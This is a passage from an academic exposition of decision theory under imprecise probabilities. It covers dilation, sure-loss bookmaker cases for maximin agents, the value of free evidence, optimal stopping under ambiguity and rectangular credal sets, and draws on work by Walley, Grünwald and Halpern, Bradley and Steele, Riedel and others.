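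Peter Walley described a case in which the range becomes wider. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, getting result X and then result Y. Each toss has a probability of exactly one half of landing heads, but the second may depend on the first in a completely unknown way. A hidden mechanism might make the second toss copy or reverse the first, either always or some of the time. The probability *t* that both tosses land heads determines the other probabilities.

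| | Y heads | Y tails |
|---|---|---|
| X heads | *t* | ½ − *t* |
| X tails | ½ − *t* | *t* |

The credal set contains one function for each value of *t* from 0 to ½. Each function gives Y a probability of *t* + (½ − *t*) = ½ of landing heads. If the agent sees X land heads, the probability that Y lands heads becomes *t* / ½ = 2*t*. If she sees tails, it becomes 1 − 2*t*. Both values range from 0 to 1 across the set, so whichever result she sees, her credence that Y lands heads goes from exactly ½ to the widest possible range.

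This is dilation. An observation dilates a claim A if, for every result *x* it could have, the range for A given *x* extends beyond the original range at both ends:

min p(A | x) < min p(A) ≤ max p(A) < max p(A | x)

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, call dilation a "uniform loss of precision by conditioning". Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, explain Walley's case of two coin tosses, X and Y, by considering the two extreme hypotheses. Heads on X guarantees heads on Y if the second toss always copies the first, and tails on Y if it always reverses the first. Before the first toss, both hypotheses give Y an even chance of heads, so not knowing which is true makes no difference, but once X is known they imply opposite results for Y.

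### A bet she accepts and then pays to cancel

Before the first toss, a bookmaker offers the agent a bet that wins $12 if Y is heads and loses $10 if it is tails. Every function in her set gives the bet an expected value of ½ × 12 − ½ × 10 = $1. If she considers only this offer, maximin, E-admissibility and maximality all require her to accept. She then sees X, and the bookmaker offers to cancel the bet if she pays him $9.

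If *q* is now the probability that Y is heads, keeping the bet has an expected value of 22*q* − 10, which ranges from −$10 to $12 as *q* goes from 0 to 1. Cancelling loses her $9 for certain, so maximin requires her to cancel. The calculation is the same whether X was heads or tails, so a naive maximin agent loses $9 however the two coins land.

| Maximin agent | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|
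| Naive | accepts, then pays to cancel | loses $9 for certain |
| Sophisticated | refuses the bet | $0 |
| Resolute | accepts and keeps the bet | wins $12 or loses $10 |

A sophisticated agent foresees that if she accepted the bet, she would later cancel it and lose $9, so she refuses. She avoids the sure loss but still carries out a plan that every function ranks below accepting and keeping the bet, which they all value at $1. She would pay up to a dollar to have the bookmaker withdraw his later offer. Not looking at X would help her just as much, so free information can have negative value for her.

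A resolute agent accepts the bet and keeps it. After she sees X, the bet's lowest expected value is −$10, while cancelling would leave her with −$9. She sacrifices only $1 in lowest expected value by keeping the bet, but the amount depends on the bookmaker's price for cancelling. If he had offered to cancel for $1, she would have sacrificed $9. The rule-worship objection applies fully here, since cancelling is now better by her own rule of choice.

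Under E-admissibility, she may either keep or cancel the bet after seeing X. Cancelling is best according to the functions that now give heads a probability below 1/22 (about 0.045), and keeping is best according to those that give it more. The rule therefore permits the sure loss without requiring it. Sud limited his forward-looking rule to agents who expect no new evidence, and extending it to this case would not rule out the loss. Refusing the bet is inadmissible because accepting and keeping it is better according to every function. There is then no safe first act, so the extended rule would require her to accept the bet and afterwards leave her free to cancel it.

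### Why this is worse than missing a profit

This agent ends up $9 poorer than if she had never dealt with the bookmaker, whereas an agent who refuses both of Elga's bets ends up as rich as she was before. The bookmaker makes the $9 without risk and without knowing anything about the coins that she doesn't, and he can do it again with another pair of tosses. She can also foresee the loss, because she will change her mind whatever X turns out to be.

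The defence that few people will ever be offered bets like Elga's is also weaker here. A bookmaker has a strong motive to look for people who will certainly lose money to him, but none to look for people who would turn down a guaranteed profit at his expense.

The earlier proof that imprecision alone does not lead to sure losses still holds, but the naive maximin agent does not meet its conditions. The proof assumes an agent who accepts a trade only if every function in her set gives that trade, taken by itself, an expected value of at least zero. Such an agent would decline to cancel for $9 and would keep the bet, because cancelling makes her $21 worse off if Y is heads and $1 better off if it is tails, and its lowest expected value is −$21.

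This policy protects her however much her range widens. Take any function *p* in her original set. The first trade is acceptable according to *p*. After any result *x*, the updated version p(· | x) is in her new set, so every later trade is acceptable according to it as well. The earlier proof then covers all the trades together. But someone who judges every trade by itself will also refuse both of Elga's bets. If she uses maximin, she avoids that mistake by judging the total position each choice would leave her in. Judging this way, combined with the wider range, makes her pay the $9.

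### Why the lowest values do not average out

Let *f* be a bet or a plan, L(f) its lowest expected value across the credal set now, and L(f | x) its lowest expected value after prior-by-prior updating on the result *x*. For any single function *p*, the expected value of *f* is an average of its expected values after each result, weighted by how probable *p* makes that result. None of those later values can be below the corresponding lowest value, so

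Eₚ(f) = Σₓ p(x) × Eₚ(f | x) ≥ Σₓ p(x) × L(f | x)

This is true of every function in the set, including the one that gives *f* its lowest expected value. Therefore

L(f) ≥ min over p in P of Σₓ p(x) × L(f | x)

In Walley's case the left side is $1 and the right side is −$10. The $11 gap is also the upper limit on what the bookmaker can take from a naive agent. He could charge her almost $1 for the bet, which is worth $1 to her beforehand, and then almost $10 to cancel it.

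For a precise believer the two sides are equal, because the only function in her set also gives the lowest value after each result. If a bet is worth $1 to her beforehand, it can't be worth less than −$9 both after heads and after tails. Suppose she thinks it very likely that the second toss copies the first, and sets *t* at 0.49. After heads the bet is worth $11.56 to her, so she keeps it. After tails it is worth −$9.56, so she pays the $9 to cancel. For her, the option to cancel raises the value of accepting the bet from $1 to $1.28.

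The gap arises because no single function gives the lowest value after both results. After heads, the lowest value comes from the function on which the second toss always reverses the first, and after tails it comes from the function on which the second toss always copies the first. On the reversing function, keeping the bet looks disastrous after heads, but she is certain to win $12 after tails. These two possibilities offset each other before she sees X, but afterward only one of them still bears on her choice.

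The same thing happened with Jaffray's urn, where the best plan was to bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails. The coin toss was unrelated to the contents of the urn, and the range for black stayed at 0 to 2/3. But whichever way the coin landed, the chance of winning the large prize by following the plan went from exactly 1/3 to a range of 0 to 2/3. The probability of winning a bet can therefore dilate even if the agent's opinion about each colour does not change.

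Grünwald and Halpern define the hull of a credal set to describe the extra possibilities that she guards against after an observation. The hull contains every function that combines any probability the set allows for X with any conditional probabilities it allows after each result. In Walley's case, the hull includes a function on which the second toss, Y, is certain to land tails whether X lands heads or tails. Her own set contains no such function, because she knows that the second toss is fair. The right side of the inequality is the lowest expected value of the bet across the hull. If a set already equals its hull, which economists call being rectangular, the two sides are equal.

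The agent lacks dynamic consistency, which is agreement between the plan judged best beforehand and the choices judged best once evidence has arrived. (Grünwald and Halpern call this time consistency and use "dynamic consistency" for a related condition on preferences between all pairs of plans.) Caution isn't the only cause of this inconsistency. Suppose an agent ranks options by their highest expected value and already holds the bet. She would sell it for $2 beforehand, because its expected value is $1 under every function. After seeing X, she would buy it back for $11, because its highest expected value is now $12. She would then have the same bet and $9 less.

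### Two games against a bookmaker

Grünwald and Halpern argue that the apparent inconsistency comes from confusing two games. In both, an agent plays against a bookmaker whose gain is her loss. The bookmaker must pick a probability function from a given set, and the games differ in when he picks it.

1. In the first game, he picks the function before anyone sees X. Chance then determines X according to that function, both players see it, the agent acts, and chance determines Y.
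2. In the second game, both players see X before he picks the function. The agent then acts, and chance determines Y according to the function he has picked.

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, in an equilibrium of the first game, the agent follows the plan that maximin recommends before the observation. In an equilibrium of the second, she makes the choice that maximin recommends after prior-by-prior updating. In each game the same strategy is right from beginning to end. Seeing X gives the agent information, but in the second game the bookmaker gets the same information, and it may be worth more to him.

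In the first game, the agent with the $12 bet should accept and keep it, because it is worth $1 whatever function the bookmaker has picked. In the second game, the bookmaker can make the second toss reverse the first if X is heads and copy it if X is tails, so Y is always tails. An agent who already holds the bet should then pay the $9 to cancel it, but she should never have accepted it. The naive agent accepts the bet as if she were playing the first game and cancels it as if she were playing the second.

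As the case is described, she has good reason to think of it as the first game, because she knows that the second toss is fair, and in the second game it would not be. But Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that people making decisions usually face no bookmaker and just don't know which probability function is correct. In that case, the analysis shows what each policy protects against, but gives no reason why someone who has just seen heads should care how well her choice would have served her after tails. Caring about that would violate separability.

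Their theorem provides a partial answer. If the credal set is convex, the best plan in the first game also has the highest expected value according to at least one function in the set. For the $12 bet, one such function treats the tosses as independent, with *t* at ¼. It still gives Y an even chance of heads after X is known, so according to it she should keep the bet at every stage. A resolute agent therefore behaves like a precise believer who has that function. She need not behave like the same precise believer in other decisions, because they may require a different function.

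In Grünwald and Halpern's own example, which has no cancellation fee, X and Y can each be 0 or 1, and the credal set contains every probability function on which the probability that Y is 1 is exactly two thirds. An agent sees X and then predicts Y, losing $1 if she is wrong. The best plan beforehand is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be, with an expected loss of one third of a dollar. But after she sees either value of X, the probability that Y is 1 can be anything from 0 to 1, so either prediction has a maximum expected loss of $1. Under maximin, she should now toss a fair coin to choose her prediction, which limits the expected loss to 50 cents.

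According to every function in the set, following that recommendation raises her expected loss from about 33 cents to 50 cents, so here she does best to ignore the information. Following it would not cause a sure loss, however, because her random prediction may turn out to be right.

In another of their examples, an agent can learn about the bookmaker's choice in the first game but not in the second. The bookmaker chooses between two functions. On the first, X is 0 with probability 0.99, and Y is 1 with probability 0.99 if X is 0 and 0.01 if X is 1. On the second, X is 1 with probability 0.99, and Y is 1 with probability 0.99 if X is 1 and 0.01 if X is 0. Both give a probability of about 0.98 that Y is 1. If the agent sees that X is 0 in the first game, she can be almost certain that he picked the first function and that Y is 1, but in the second game she has no idea which function he picked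 or whether Y is 1.

Prior-by-prior updating yields a range of 0.01 to 0.99 for the second game. It gives full weight to a function that assigned the observed result a probability of only 0.01. This fault differs from the one in Walley's case, where every function gives X an even chance of heads, so seeing X is not evidence for or against any of them.

### Whether dilation is a defect

Critics of dilation find it absurd that an observation should leave a person less certain whatever its result. Wasserman and Seidenfeld note that dilation conflicts with a familiar Bayesian theorem that free information is worth acquiring before a final decision. Outside probability theory, *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025) traces the failure of two postulates for rational belief change to a related loss of precision, which can occur even if the new information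 is consistent with what the person already believed.

A theorem that Seidenfeld and Wasserman published in 1993 restricts when dilation can occur. If an observation dilates a claim A, then for each result *x*, A and *x* are negatively correlated under any function in the set that gives A its lowest probability after *x*, and positively correlated under any function that gives A its highest. This is because if p(A | x) is below the whole original range for A, it is below p(A), which is what negative correlation means. In Walley's case, heads on the first toss is negatively correlated with heads on the second if *t* is below ¼ and positively correlated if *t* is above ¼. If the tosses were independent under every function in the set, seeing one would leave the range for the other unchanged.

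So dilation occurs only if the agent's credal set leaves open some connection between what she observes and what she has an opinion about. In 2010 Roger White described a puzzle in which there seems to be no such connection. In Pedersen and Wheeler's version, someone tosses two coins independently, the first fair and the second with an unknown bias. The agent does not see how they land, but an observer truthfully announces whether they match.

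Let *b* be the probability that the second coin lands heads. The probability that the coins match is one half whatever *b* is, because the first coin is fair. The probability that both land heads is *b*/2. So if you are told that the coins match, the probability that the first landed heads becomes (*b*/2) / ½ = *b*. If you are told that they differ, it becomes 1 − *b*. Since *b* can be almost anything from 0 to 1, either report dilates your credence that the first coin landed heads from one half to nearly the whole range, even though you know that coin is fair.

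White takes this as a decisive objection to imprecise credences. You seem to learn nothing about a fair coin by hearing that it matches a coin you know nothing about. But if your credence that the fair coin landed heads should stay at one half after you hear "match", your credence that the other coin landed heads must then be one half too, rather than a range.

Joyce replies that the announcement is relevant to the first coin. If you knew that the second coin lands heads nine times in ten, hearing that the coins match should raise your credence in heads on the first to 0.9. If you knew that it lands heads one time in ten, the announcement should lower your credence to 0.1. When you don't know the bias, you don't know whether the announcement favors heads or tails, but this doesn't make it irrelevant. Treating the announcement and the first toss as independent would require *b* to be exactly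 one half, and you have no evidence that it is.

*Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, by Topey, argues that Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs in White's case if one also accepts Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Roughly, this principle requires a person's present opinions to agree with the opinions she expects to have later. Topey concludes that defenders of imprecise credences must either give a compelling reason to reject Reflection or admit that the rational credences in this case are precise.

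A defender can reply that every function in the set satisfies the principle. A function that gives heads probability *b* after "match" gives it 1 − *b* after "differ", and these average to one half. The conflict appears only if one considers the two later ranges and ignores how they are linked. This reply fits the idea that a credal set contains more information than its ranges. It helps an agent who chooses by maximin less, because she considers only the lowest value after each announcement and so ignores the link when she acts.

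According to Pedersen and Wheeler, Joyce and White are each half right, because several relations that coincide for a precise believer come apart for an imprecise one:

- Two events are completely stochastically independent if p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B) for every function in the set.
- B is epistemically irrelevant to A if the range for A stays the same whether one learns that B is true or that it is false.
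- A and B are epistemically independent if each is epistemically irrelevant to the other.

Complete independence implies epistemic independence, but the converse is false. Pedersen and Wheeler imagine a thick coin that lands on its black side or its white side with probability 0.3 each, and on its edge with probability 0.4. Someone tosses it twice and announces a colour each time. If it lands on its edge, he chooses black or white for unknown reasons. The probability that he announces black on the second toss ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, whatever he announced on the first, so the first announcement is irrelevant to the second. Yet his choices may be linked, so the two announcements need not be completely independent.

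They propose that in White's case the announcement and the first toss are dependent, as Joyce says, but that you may still treat the announcement as irrelevant to the first toss, as White says. Learning how the first coin landed would still dilate your credence that the coins match. They build a credal set to represent this irrelevance, but acknowledge that a set must be built differently for your credence in a match to dilate.

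A single set of priors, updated prior by prior, can't produce both results. If every function in the set gives probability ½ to heads on the first toss, to a match, and to heads on the first toss given a match, then by Bayes' theorem each gives a match probability (½ × ½) / ½ = ½ after heads on the first toss. Learning the first result therefore causes no dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler's proposal thus amounts to suspending prior-by-prior updating when you hear the announcement. That may be reasonable, but it changes the rule, and Joyce was defending the consequences of the usual one.

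They also argue that keeping a credence of one half does no harm in practice. Suppose that each time the two coins match, you guess how the first one landed, winning one euro if you are right and losing one if you are wrong. If you choose your guesses by tossing another fair coin, your expected gain is zero whatever the bias of the second coin. But an agent whose credence had dilated would also randomise if she followed maximin, because always guessing heads or always guessing tails could lose money on average. An agent with a credence of exactly one half would think all ways of guessing equally good. She might therefore always guess heads, which would ruin her if the second coin were biased towards tails. So randomising is safe, but that is no reason to prefer the undilated credence.

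Some updating rules avoid dilation in cases like these, but they may cause the opposite problem, contraction, in which the range of credences narrows whatever one learns. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) argues that contraction should be no less unsettling than dilation. If every possible result would justify a narrower range, it is hard to see why the person needed to make the observation.

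Pedersen and Wheeler accept that dilation is reasonable for Walley's coins, because how the second toss depends on the first is unknown. They compare it to a warning about a possible interaction. Even if her wide range after seeing X is the right response to the evidence, it doesn't follow that she should pay $9 to cancel the bet. The choice of updating rule matters more with White's coins. If she holds the same $12 bet on the fair coin and updates prior by prior, she pays the $9 under maximin after either announcement. If she treats the announcement as irrelevant, as Pedersen and Wheeler allow, the bet is still worth $1 to her, so she keeps it.

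## Whether to seek more evidence, and when to stop

In the two-coin bet, a maximin agent would have done better not to see the first coin land. This is surprising because free evidence seems worth having before a choice, since one can always ignore it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a precise believer never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. His proof does not extend to imprecise believers, and some of them would even pay to avoid looking. The same difficulty affects anyone deciding how long to collect evidence before an irreversible act.

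### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent with a single probability function *p* must choose one of several acts, and can first observe which of several results *x* has occurred. If she doesn't look, she has to choose one act *a* for all the results. If she looks, she can choose a different act after each. The two situations are worth

Without looking: maxₐ Σₓ p(x) × Eₚ(a | x)

Looking first: Σₓ p(x) × maxₐ Eₚ(a | x)

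Let *a*\* be the best act without looking. After any result she can still choose *a*\*, so the best act at that point is worth at least as much as *a*\*. Averaged over the results, looking is therefore worth at least as much as not looking. Looking is worth more if some result with positive probability would make another act better than *a*\*.

*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds eight black marbles and two white ones, and urn Y holds two black and eight white. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins $3 or loses $1, so without further information it is worth $1 in expectation. If the agent first learns which urn the coin selected, she will take the bet for urn X, where it is worth $2.20, and decline it for urn Y, where it is worth −$0.20. Looking therefore raises the expected value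 of her situation from $1 to $1.10. She may still learn that the urn is Y, which lowers her expected winnings to $0, but the theorem concerns only what she expects before she looks.

The proof makes four assumptions:

- The agent has precise credences and conditions them on what she learns.
- She maximises expected value both before and after looking.
- She is certain beforehand that she will update and choose in this way.
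- Looking costs nothing, and it changes neither her options nor the value of their results.

The last assumption excludes some evidence that we would ordinarily call free. In Bradley and Steele's example, someone is deciding between reading *Murder on the Orient Express* and going for a walk, and a friend offers to name the murderer. She has good reason to refuse, because knowing the answer would spoil the book. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the information would change the value of one of her options.

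### Paying not to look

Suppose a maximin agent can accept or decline the two-coin bet only once. Without seeing the first coin, she values the chance to win $12 or lose $10 at $1, so she accepts. If she looks first, her range of credences dilates, so she declines and gets nothing. If she foresees this, she values not looking at $1 and looking at $0, so she would pay up to $1 not to look.

One step of Good's proof still holds for her. After either result, the lowest expected value of the act she chooses is at least as high as that of accepting the bet. But the averaging step fails, because the lowest expected value of accepting is $1 before the result and −$10 after either one.

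The theorem still holds for each function in her credal set taken alone. Let *t* be the probability that both coins land heads. Someone with a precise value for *t* would accept the bet after heads if *t* is above about 0.23, and after tails if *t* is below about 0.27. Looking first is worth between $1 and $6 to that person, depending on *t*. So looking first has the higher expected value under every function in the set, provided that the same function is also used to make the choice that follows.

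Bradley and Steele explain the conflict by treating the credal set as a committee. In their main example, the two urns contain ten marbles each, and ten of the twenty marbles are black, but nobody knows how they are divided. The bet on black is again worth $1 if the committee doesn't look at which urn the coin selected. Mrs. Black thinks all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr. White thinks they are all in urn Y. Each would like to look and then decide alone. But the committee will decide, and if it uses maximin, it will decline the bet whichever urn was selected, so both members prefer not to look.

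A sophisticated maximin agent could safely look at the evidence if she trusted herself to accept the bet afterwards, but she doesn't. She is like Odysseus, who would have done better to stay untied and remain on board, but had his crew tie him to the mast because he couldn't trust himself to stay once he heard the sirens. A resolute agent does trust herself to accept the bet, so free evidence can't lower the value of her situation.

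Elga believes that a 2004 article by Teddy Seidenfeld, which contrasts maximin with E-admissibility, was the first to show that maximin can require such payments. He adds that Yoaav Isaacs made the same point with a very simple case in an unpublished 2012 note. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) contains a decision problem that Bradley and Steele describe as similar to their own.

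### Rules that permit an agent to refuse evidence

Bradley and Steele begin with three claims that can't all be true:

1. Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
2. Imprecise credences are rationally permissible.
3. Every plausible rule for imprecise believers allows them to pay to avoid free evidence.

They keep prior-by-prior updating, assume that agents are sophisticated, and ask what different choice rules then imply. They think maximality fares better than maximin. To apply maximality here, they first need a way to value an option when the agent can't tell what she will do afterwards.

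Under maximality, the committee may accept or decline the bet for each urn, so the value Mrs. Black assigns to looking first depends on what the committee would do afterward. Looking is worth $1.50 to her if the committee accepts only for urn X, as she would like, $1 if it accepts for both urns, nothing if it declines for both, and −$0.50 if it accepts only for urn Y. Bradley and Steele keep all four values. They rule out an option only if there is one alternative whose lowest possible value is higher than the option's highest, according to every function in the set.

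On this version of maximality, the agent is always permitted to look at free evidence. After any result, maximality permits the act that a given credence function in her set favours, because that function ranks no other act above it. So one possible value of looking is the value it would have if that function governed every later choice, and by Good's theorem this is at least the value of not looking. The agent may also refuse the evidence, or even pay to refuse it.

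E-admissibility gives the same verdict, permitting the agent to look or to pay not to, but requiring neither. Bradley and Steele extend it by permitting an option if, according to at least one function in the credal set, no alternative is certain to be better. Looking first passes this test for every function in any credal set. Paying a small amount not to look passes it in the urn case. For example, according to a function that gives each urn an even chance of yielding black, looking is worth anything from nothing to $1 and betting without looking is worth $1 minus the payment, so looking is not certain to be better.

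Bradley and Steele therefore weaken the first of their three claims. They think a rule is acceptable if it never *requires* anyone to refuse free evidence. Maximality and E-admissibility meet this standard, but maximin does not. They consider redefining "free" so that evidence counts as free only if following one's theory wouldn't mean paying to avoid it, but reject this because Good's definition is clear and applies to many theories. They also don't think dilation is a good reason to abandon prior-by-prior updating.

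By their own method of valuing options, Mrs. Black's lowest value for looking is −$0.50, so their standard lets her pay any amount up to $1.50 not to look. If she pays $1.20 and then takes a bet worth $1, she expects to lose 20 cents according to every function in her set. She could have avoided that loss by looking for free and declining the bet. The rule permits the payment because it also lets her bet on the wrong urn after looking.

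The result also depends on the agent assigning no probability to her later choice. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she will accept the bet after looking, whichever urn it is and however the marbles are divided. Looking is then worth 50 cents according to every function, because the gains and losses from betting on the two urns average to $1 and she expects to bet half the time. Not looking is worth $1. Both maximality and E-admissibility now require her to refuse the free evidence, and to pay up to 50 cents to avoid it if necessary. Someone who wavers as Mahtani describes could well make this estimate. So permissive rules avoid requiring ignorance only if an agent's uncertainty about her later choices is as imprecise as Bradley and Steele assume.

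Their argument that no rule can do better starts from two axioms of expected utility theory, ordering and independence. Ordering requires an agent to be able to rank all her options. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers "A if Z happens, otherwise C" to "B if Z happens, otherwise C". Maximality and E-admissibility violate ordering, and maximin violates independence.

In Jaffray's urn, for instance, maximin ranks the red ticket above the black one. Suppose, however, that the agent will hold the yellow ticket if a fair coin lands tails. The lowest expected value of the whole arrangement is then about $17.67 if she takes red after heads and $35.33 if she takes black. She would pay up to $17.67 to commit to black before seeing the coin, because once she sees heads she will take red.

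Seidenfeld showed in 1988 that a sophisticated agent can be led to avoid information in this way whenever combining A and B each with C reverses her preference between them. Bradley and Steele conclude that it is better to give up ordering, since permissive rules at least allow the agent to gather the evidence. Their conclusion applies only to agents who are sophisticated and not resolute.

### When to stop looking

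Evidence usually arrives in stages, and each stage takes time or money. In the 1940s Abraham Wald studied how an agent should choose between acting on what she knows and making another observation first. An agent with precise credences can solve this problem by backward induction, comparing the value of acting now with the expected value of continuing. Wald suggested guarding against the worst case when the probabilities are unknown, an approach that anticipated maximin.

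Riedel's *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (2007) shows that backward induction can mislead a maximin agent. His example amounts to choosing when to stop in a bet on two tosses of a coin. The coin's probability of heads is either one third or two thirds, the same for both tosses. Before the first toss, the agent can take $2.50. After it, she can take $3 if the coin landed heads or $1 if it landed tails. Waiting for the second toss pays $6 if the tosses differ and nothing if they match.

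Under either probability, the chance that the tosses differ is 4/9, so waiting for both is worth $2.67. But after heads on the first toss, the chance of tails on the second may be only one third. Waiting then has a lowest expected value of $2, so she takes the $3. After tails she waits, since $2 is more than $1. Because she foresees these choices, she values waiting at the start at only ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 2 = $2.33. She therefore takes the $2.50, although both functions in her set agree that waiting for both tosses would be better.

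Riedel avoids such cases by assuming that the credal set is time-consistent, which is the same condition as rectangularity. For any two functions in the set and any rule for switching between them as evidence arrives, the set must also contain the function that follows the first until the switch and the second afterwards. The set in the coin example violates this condition because it contains no function that gives heads a probability of one third on the first toss and two thirds on the second.

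If we add all such functions, the lowest expected value of waiting for both tosses falls from $2.67 to $2, because a tail after heads and a head after tails can now both have a probability of only one third. Taking the $2.50 is then also the best plan beforehand. The conflict disappears, but only because the agent now allows for the coin's bias changing between tosses, which the original example ruled out.

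With a time-consistent set, backward induction works as it does for a precise believer. Let Xₜ be what she gets by stopping at time *t*, and let Uₜ be the value of her situation. At the last date U equals X, and at every earlier date

Uₜ = max { Xₜ, min over p in P of Eₚ(Uₜ₊₁ | evidence at t) }

She should stop as soon as U equals the payoff from stopping. Riedel proves that this is also the earliest optimal time to stop for a precise believer whose credence function is some member of the set. In problems where she gains from upward moves in a price, for example, she can act as if each upward move had its lowest possible probability. He applies the theory to exercising financial options and to finding a parking space close to one's destination. The published version, Riedel's *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors* (2009), also uses a minimax theorem to relate the theory to the classical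 one.

### Searching too long and giving up too soon

*Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff 2022) studies a sophisticated maximin agent who updates prior by prior and knows that her credal set is not time-consistent. In one illustration, a theorist is trying to prove a theorem that may be false. At any moment she can declare it true, declare it false, or keep searching for a proof at a constant cost. If the theorem is true, she has the same chance of finding a proof in each period. If it is false, she will never find one. Finding a proof therefore shows that the theorem is true, and each period without one makes it less probable.

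Suppose a correct declaration is worth $100 and a wrong one nothing, searching costs $10 a month, and proofs of a true theorem arrive at an average rate of one a month. Their formulas imply that a precise believer should search as long as her probability for the theorem is between 0.1 and about 0.84. At 0.1, the expected gain from finding a proof is $10 a month, which just covers the cost of searching. If she starts at 0.5 and finds nothing, she stops searching after 2.2 months.

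Now let the theorist's credence range from 0.3 to 0.7. The best plan at the outset is to search for 2.1 months and then declare the theorem false. This plan has an expected value of $79 whether the theorem is true or false, so it has the same value under every credence function in her set. But if 2.1 months pass without a proof, her credence ranges from about 0.05 to 0.22. The lowest expected value of declaring the theorem false is then $78, while that of searching for another month or so is $83, so she keeps searching. A naive agent gives up only after three months, when the top of her range reaches 0.1.

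The credence function that gives the lowest expected value changes during the search. At first the main danger is wasting time on a false theorem, so the low end of her range matters most. Near the end, the high end matters most because the main danger is rejecting a true theorem. This reversal doesn't require dilation, since her range for the theorem moves down as she fails to find a proof and would shrink to the single value 1 if she found one.

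As the theorist sees it at the start, a three-month search has a lowest expected value of $74.40, about $4.60 less than that of the best plan. If she is sophisticated, she knows she will search for that long unless she stops herself earlier. But declaring the theorem false at once would be a poor choice if it is true. Auster and colleagues show that she should randomise between stopping and continuing during a middle phase of the search.

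In this example, she searches for the first nine days. For about the next twenty, she may stop at any moment and declare the theorem false, at a random rate of between 21% and 24% a month. If she finds no proof in that phase, there is about a 14% chance that she gives up during it. Otherwise, she searches until the three months are over. The random stopping makes the value of her situation the same whether the theorem is true or false. A higher rate would leave her more exposed to rejecting a true theorem, and a lower rate to searching in vain for a proof of a false one.

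She may therefore give up while every function in her credal set gives the theorem a probability between 0.14 and 0.64. A precise believer with any probability in that range would keep searching. Like an agent who refuses free evidence, the theorist avoids further evidence because she disagrees with what she will later do. The precaution raises the lowest expected value of the search only from $74.40 to about $74.90, whereas keeping to the original plan would have given her $79.

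People stop early only if their range is wide enough. With the same payoffs, someone whose range is centred on 0.5 and narrower than about 0.35 to 0.65 never stops early, though she still searches for longer than she planned. As the range widens, the earliest time she might give up gets earlier and the latest gets later. If her range is 0 to 1, failing to find a proof never changes it. She then gives up at a constant rate of about 32% a month, so her search for a proof of a false theorem lasts more than three months on average. A precise believer who started out confident that the theorem was false would soon stop, but failed searches can never make her confident of that.

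The theorist stops at random only if she thinks of the worst-case function as fixed before chance decides whether she stops, and this assumption is disputed. If she instead applies maximin separately to each outcome of the random choice, she gains nothing by randomising. Auster and colleagues show that, if payoffs are symmetric and the range is wide enough, she then gives up for certain at one point, although she would search both just before and just after it. So she may still give up early, but the twenty-day phase of random stopping disappears. They find the same combination of long searches and early exits when evidence accumulates gradually and never proves either answer.

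They cite a 2016 survey by Emily Barkley-Levenson and Craig Fox as possible support from psychology. In the survey, indecisive people also tended to be more impulsive. This correlation fits the model, but it does not show that people give up early because they foresee searching for too long. Barkley-Levenson and Fox suggest that both traits come from a wish to avoid the unpleasantness of choosing.

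Epstein and Ji's *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) studies a similar problem with a time-consistent set. An agent can bet on drawing red or blue from an urn of uncertain composition, or bet on another urn with known odds. Before choosing, she can pay for noisy information about the first urn. The more ambiguity she has about that urn, the longer she samples, up to a cutoff that depends on the payoffs, the cost of sampling and the noise. Beyond the cutoff, she doesn't sample at all. If she does sample, she always ends by betting on red or blue, because the bet with known odds could be best later only if it had been best at the start.

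Wide ranges lead to both long searches and refusals in this model too, but the refusals have a different cause. Epstein and Ji's agent refuses evidence only when it costs more than it is worth to her. She would carry out any plan she judged best at the outset, including a plan to ignore what she learned, so she would never pay to avoid free evidence. Like a precise believer, she continues until the evidence reaches one of two fixed limits, rather than giving up at random in the middle of a search, and a single function in her set gives the lowest expected value throughout. Auster and colleagues' theorist has no such function, because her credal set leaves open whether the theorem is true but fixes how one stage of the search bears on the next.

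## Belief sets and updating rules that restore consistency

A maximin agent's plans can conflict with her later choices if she updates prior by prior and her credal set is not rectangular. She can avoid the conflict by starting with a larger set or by updating differently. Either change stops the bookmaker in the two-coin case from taking $9 from her, but only updating differently lets her accept the bet and keep it.

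### Rectangular sets

Suppose an agent will learn which of the events E₁ to Eₙ has occurred. Formally, the rectangular hull of her credal set P is

rect(P) = { Σᵢ p₀(Eᵢ) × pᵢ(· | Eᵢ) : p₀, p₁, …, pₙ in P }

Here p₀ supplies the probabilities of the events, and the other functions supply the probabilities conditional on each event. Her set is rectangular if it equals this hull. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, picture the functions as experts who advise a government. Each function the hull adds is a new expert, who agrees with one colleague about how likely each piece of evidence is and with others about what to conclude from it. The paper proves that the hull is the largest group that adds no new opinions about how likely the evidence is or what to conclude from it.

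In the two-coin case, let *r* be the probability that the second coin lands heads if the first does, and *s* the probability that it lands heads if the first lands tails. The agent knows that the second coin is fair, so every function in her set satisfies *r* + *s* = 1. On a graph with *r* and *s* as axes, these functions form a diagonal of a square. The hull includes every combination of *r* and *s*, so it fills the whole square.

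Some credal sets are rectangular from the start. Suppose one source puts the probability of a rain forecast between 0.3 and 0.5. A second source puts the probability of rain between 0.7 and 0.9 after such a forecast, and between 0.1 and 0.2 otherwise. If the agent knows of nothing that links these figures, she has no reason to exclude any combination of them, so her set is rectangular. Her credence in rain then ranges from 0.28 to 0.55.

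### When rectangularity is enough

Let L(f) be the lowest expected value of a plan *f* across the probability functions in a set, and let L(f | x) be its lowest expected value after the agent learns result x. If the set is rectangular, we can calculate L(f) by averaging the values L(f | x) under each function's probabilities for the results and taking the lowest average. Suppose the agent ranks plans by their lowest expected value, and would rank *f* at least as high as another plan *g* whatever she learned. Then L(f | x) is at least as high as L(g | x) for every x, so L(f) is at least as high as L(g).

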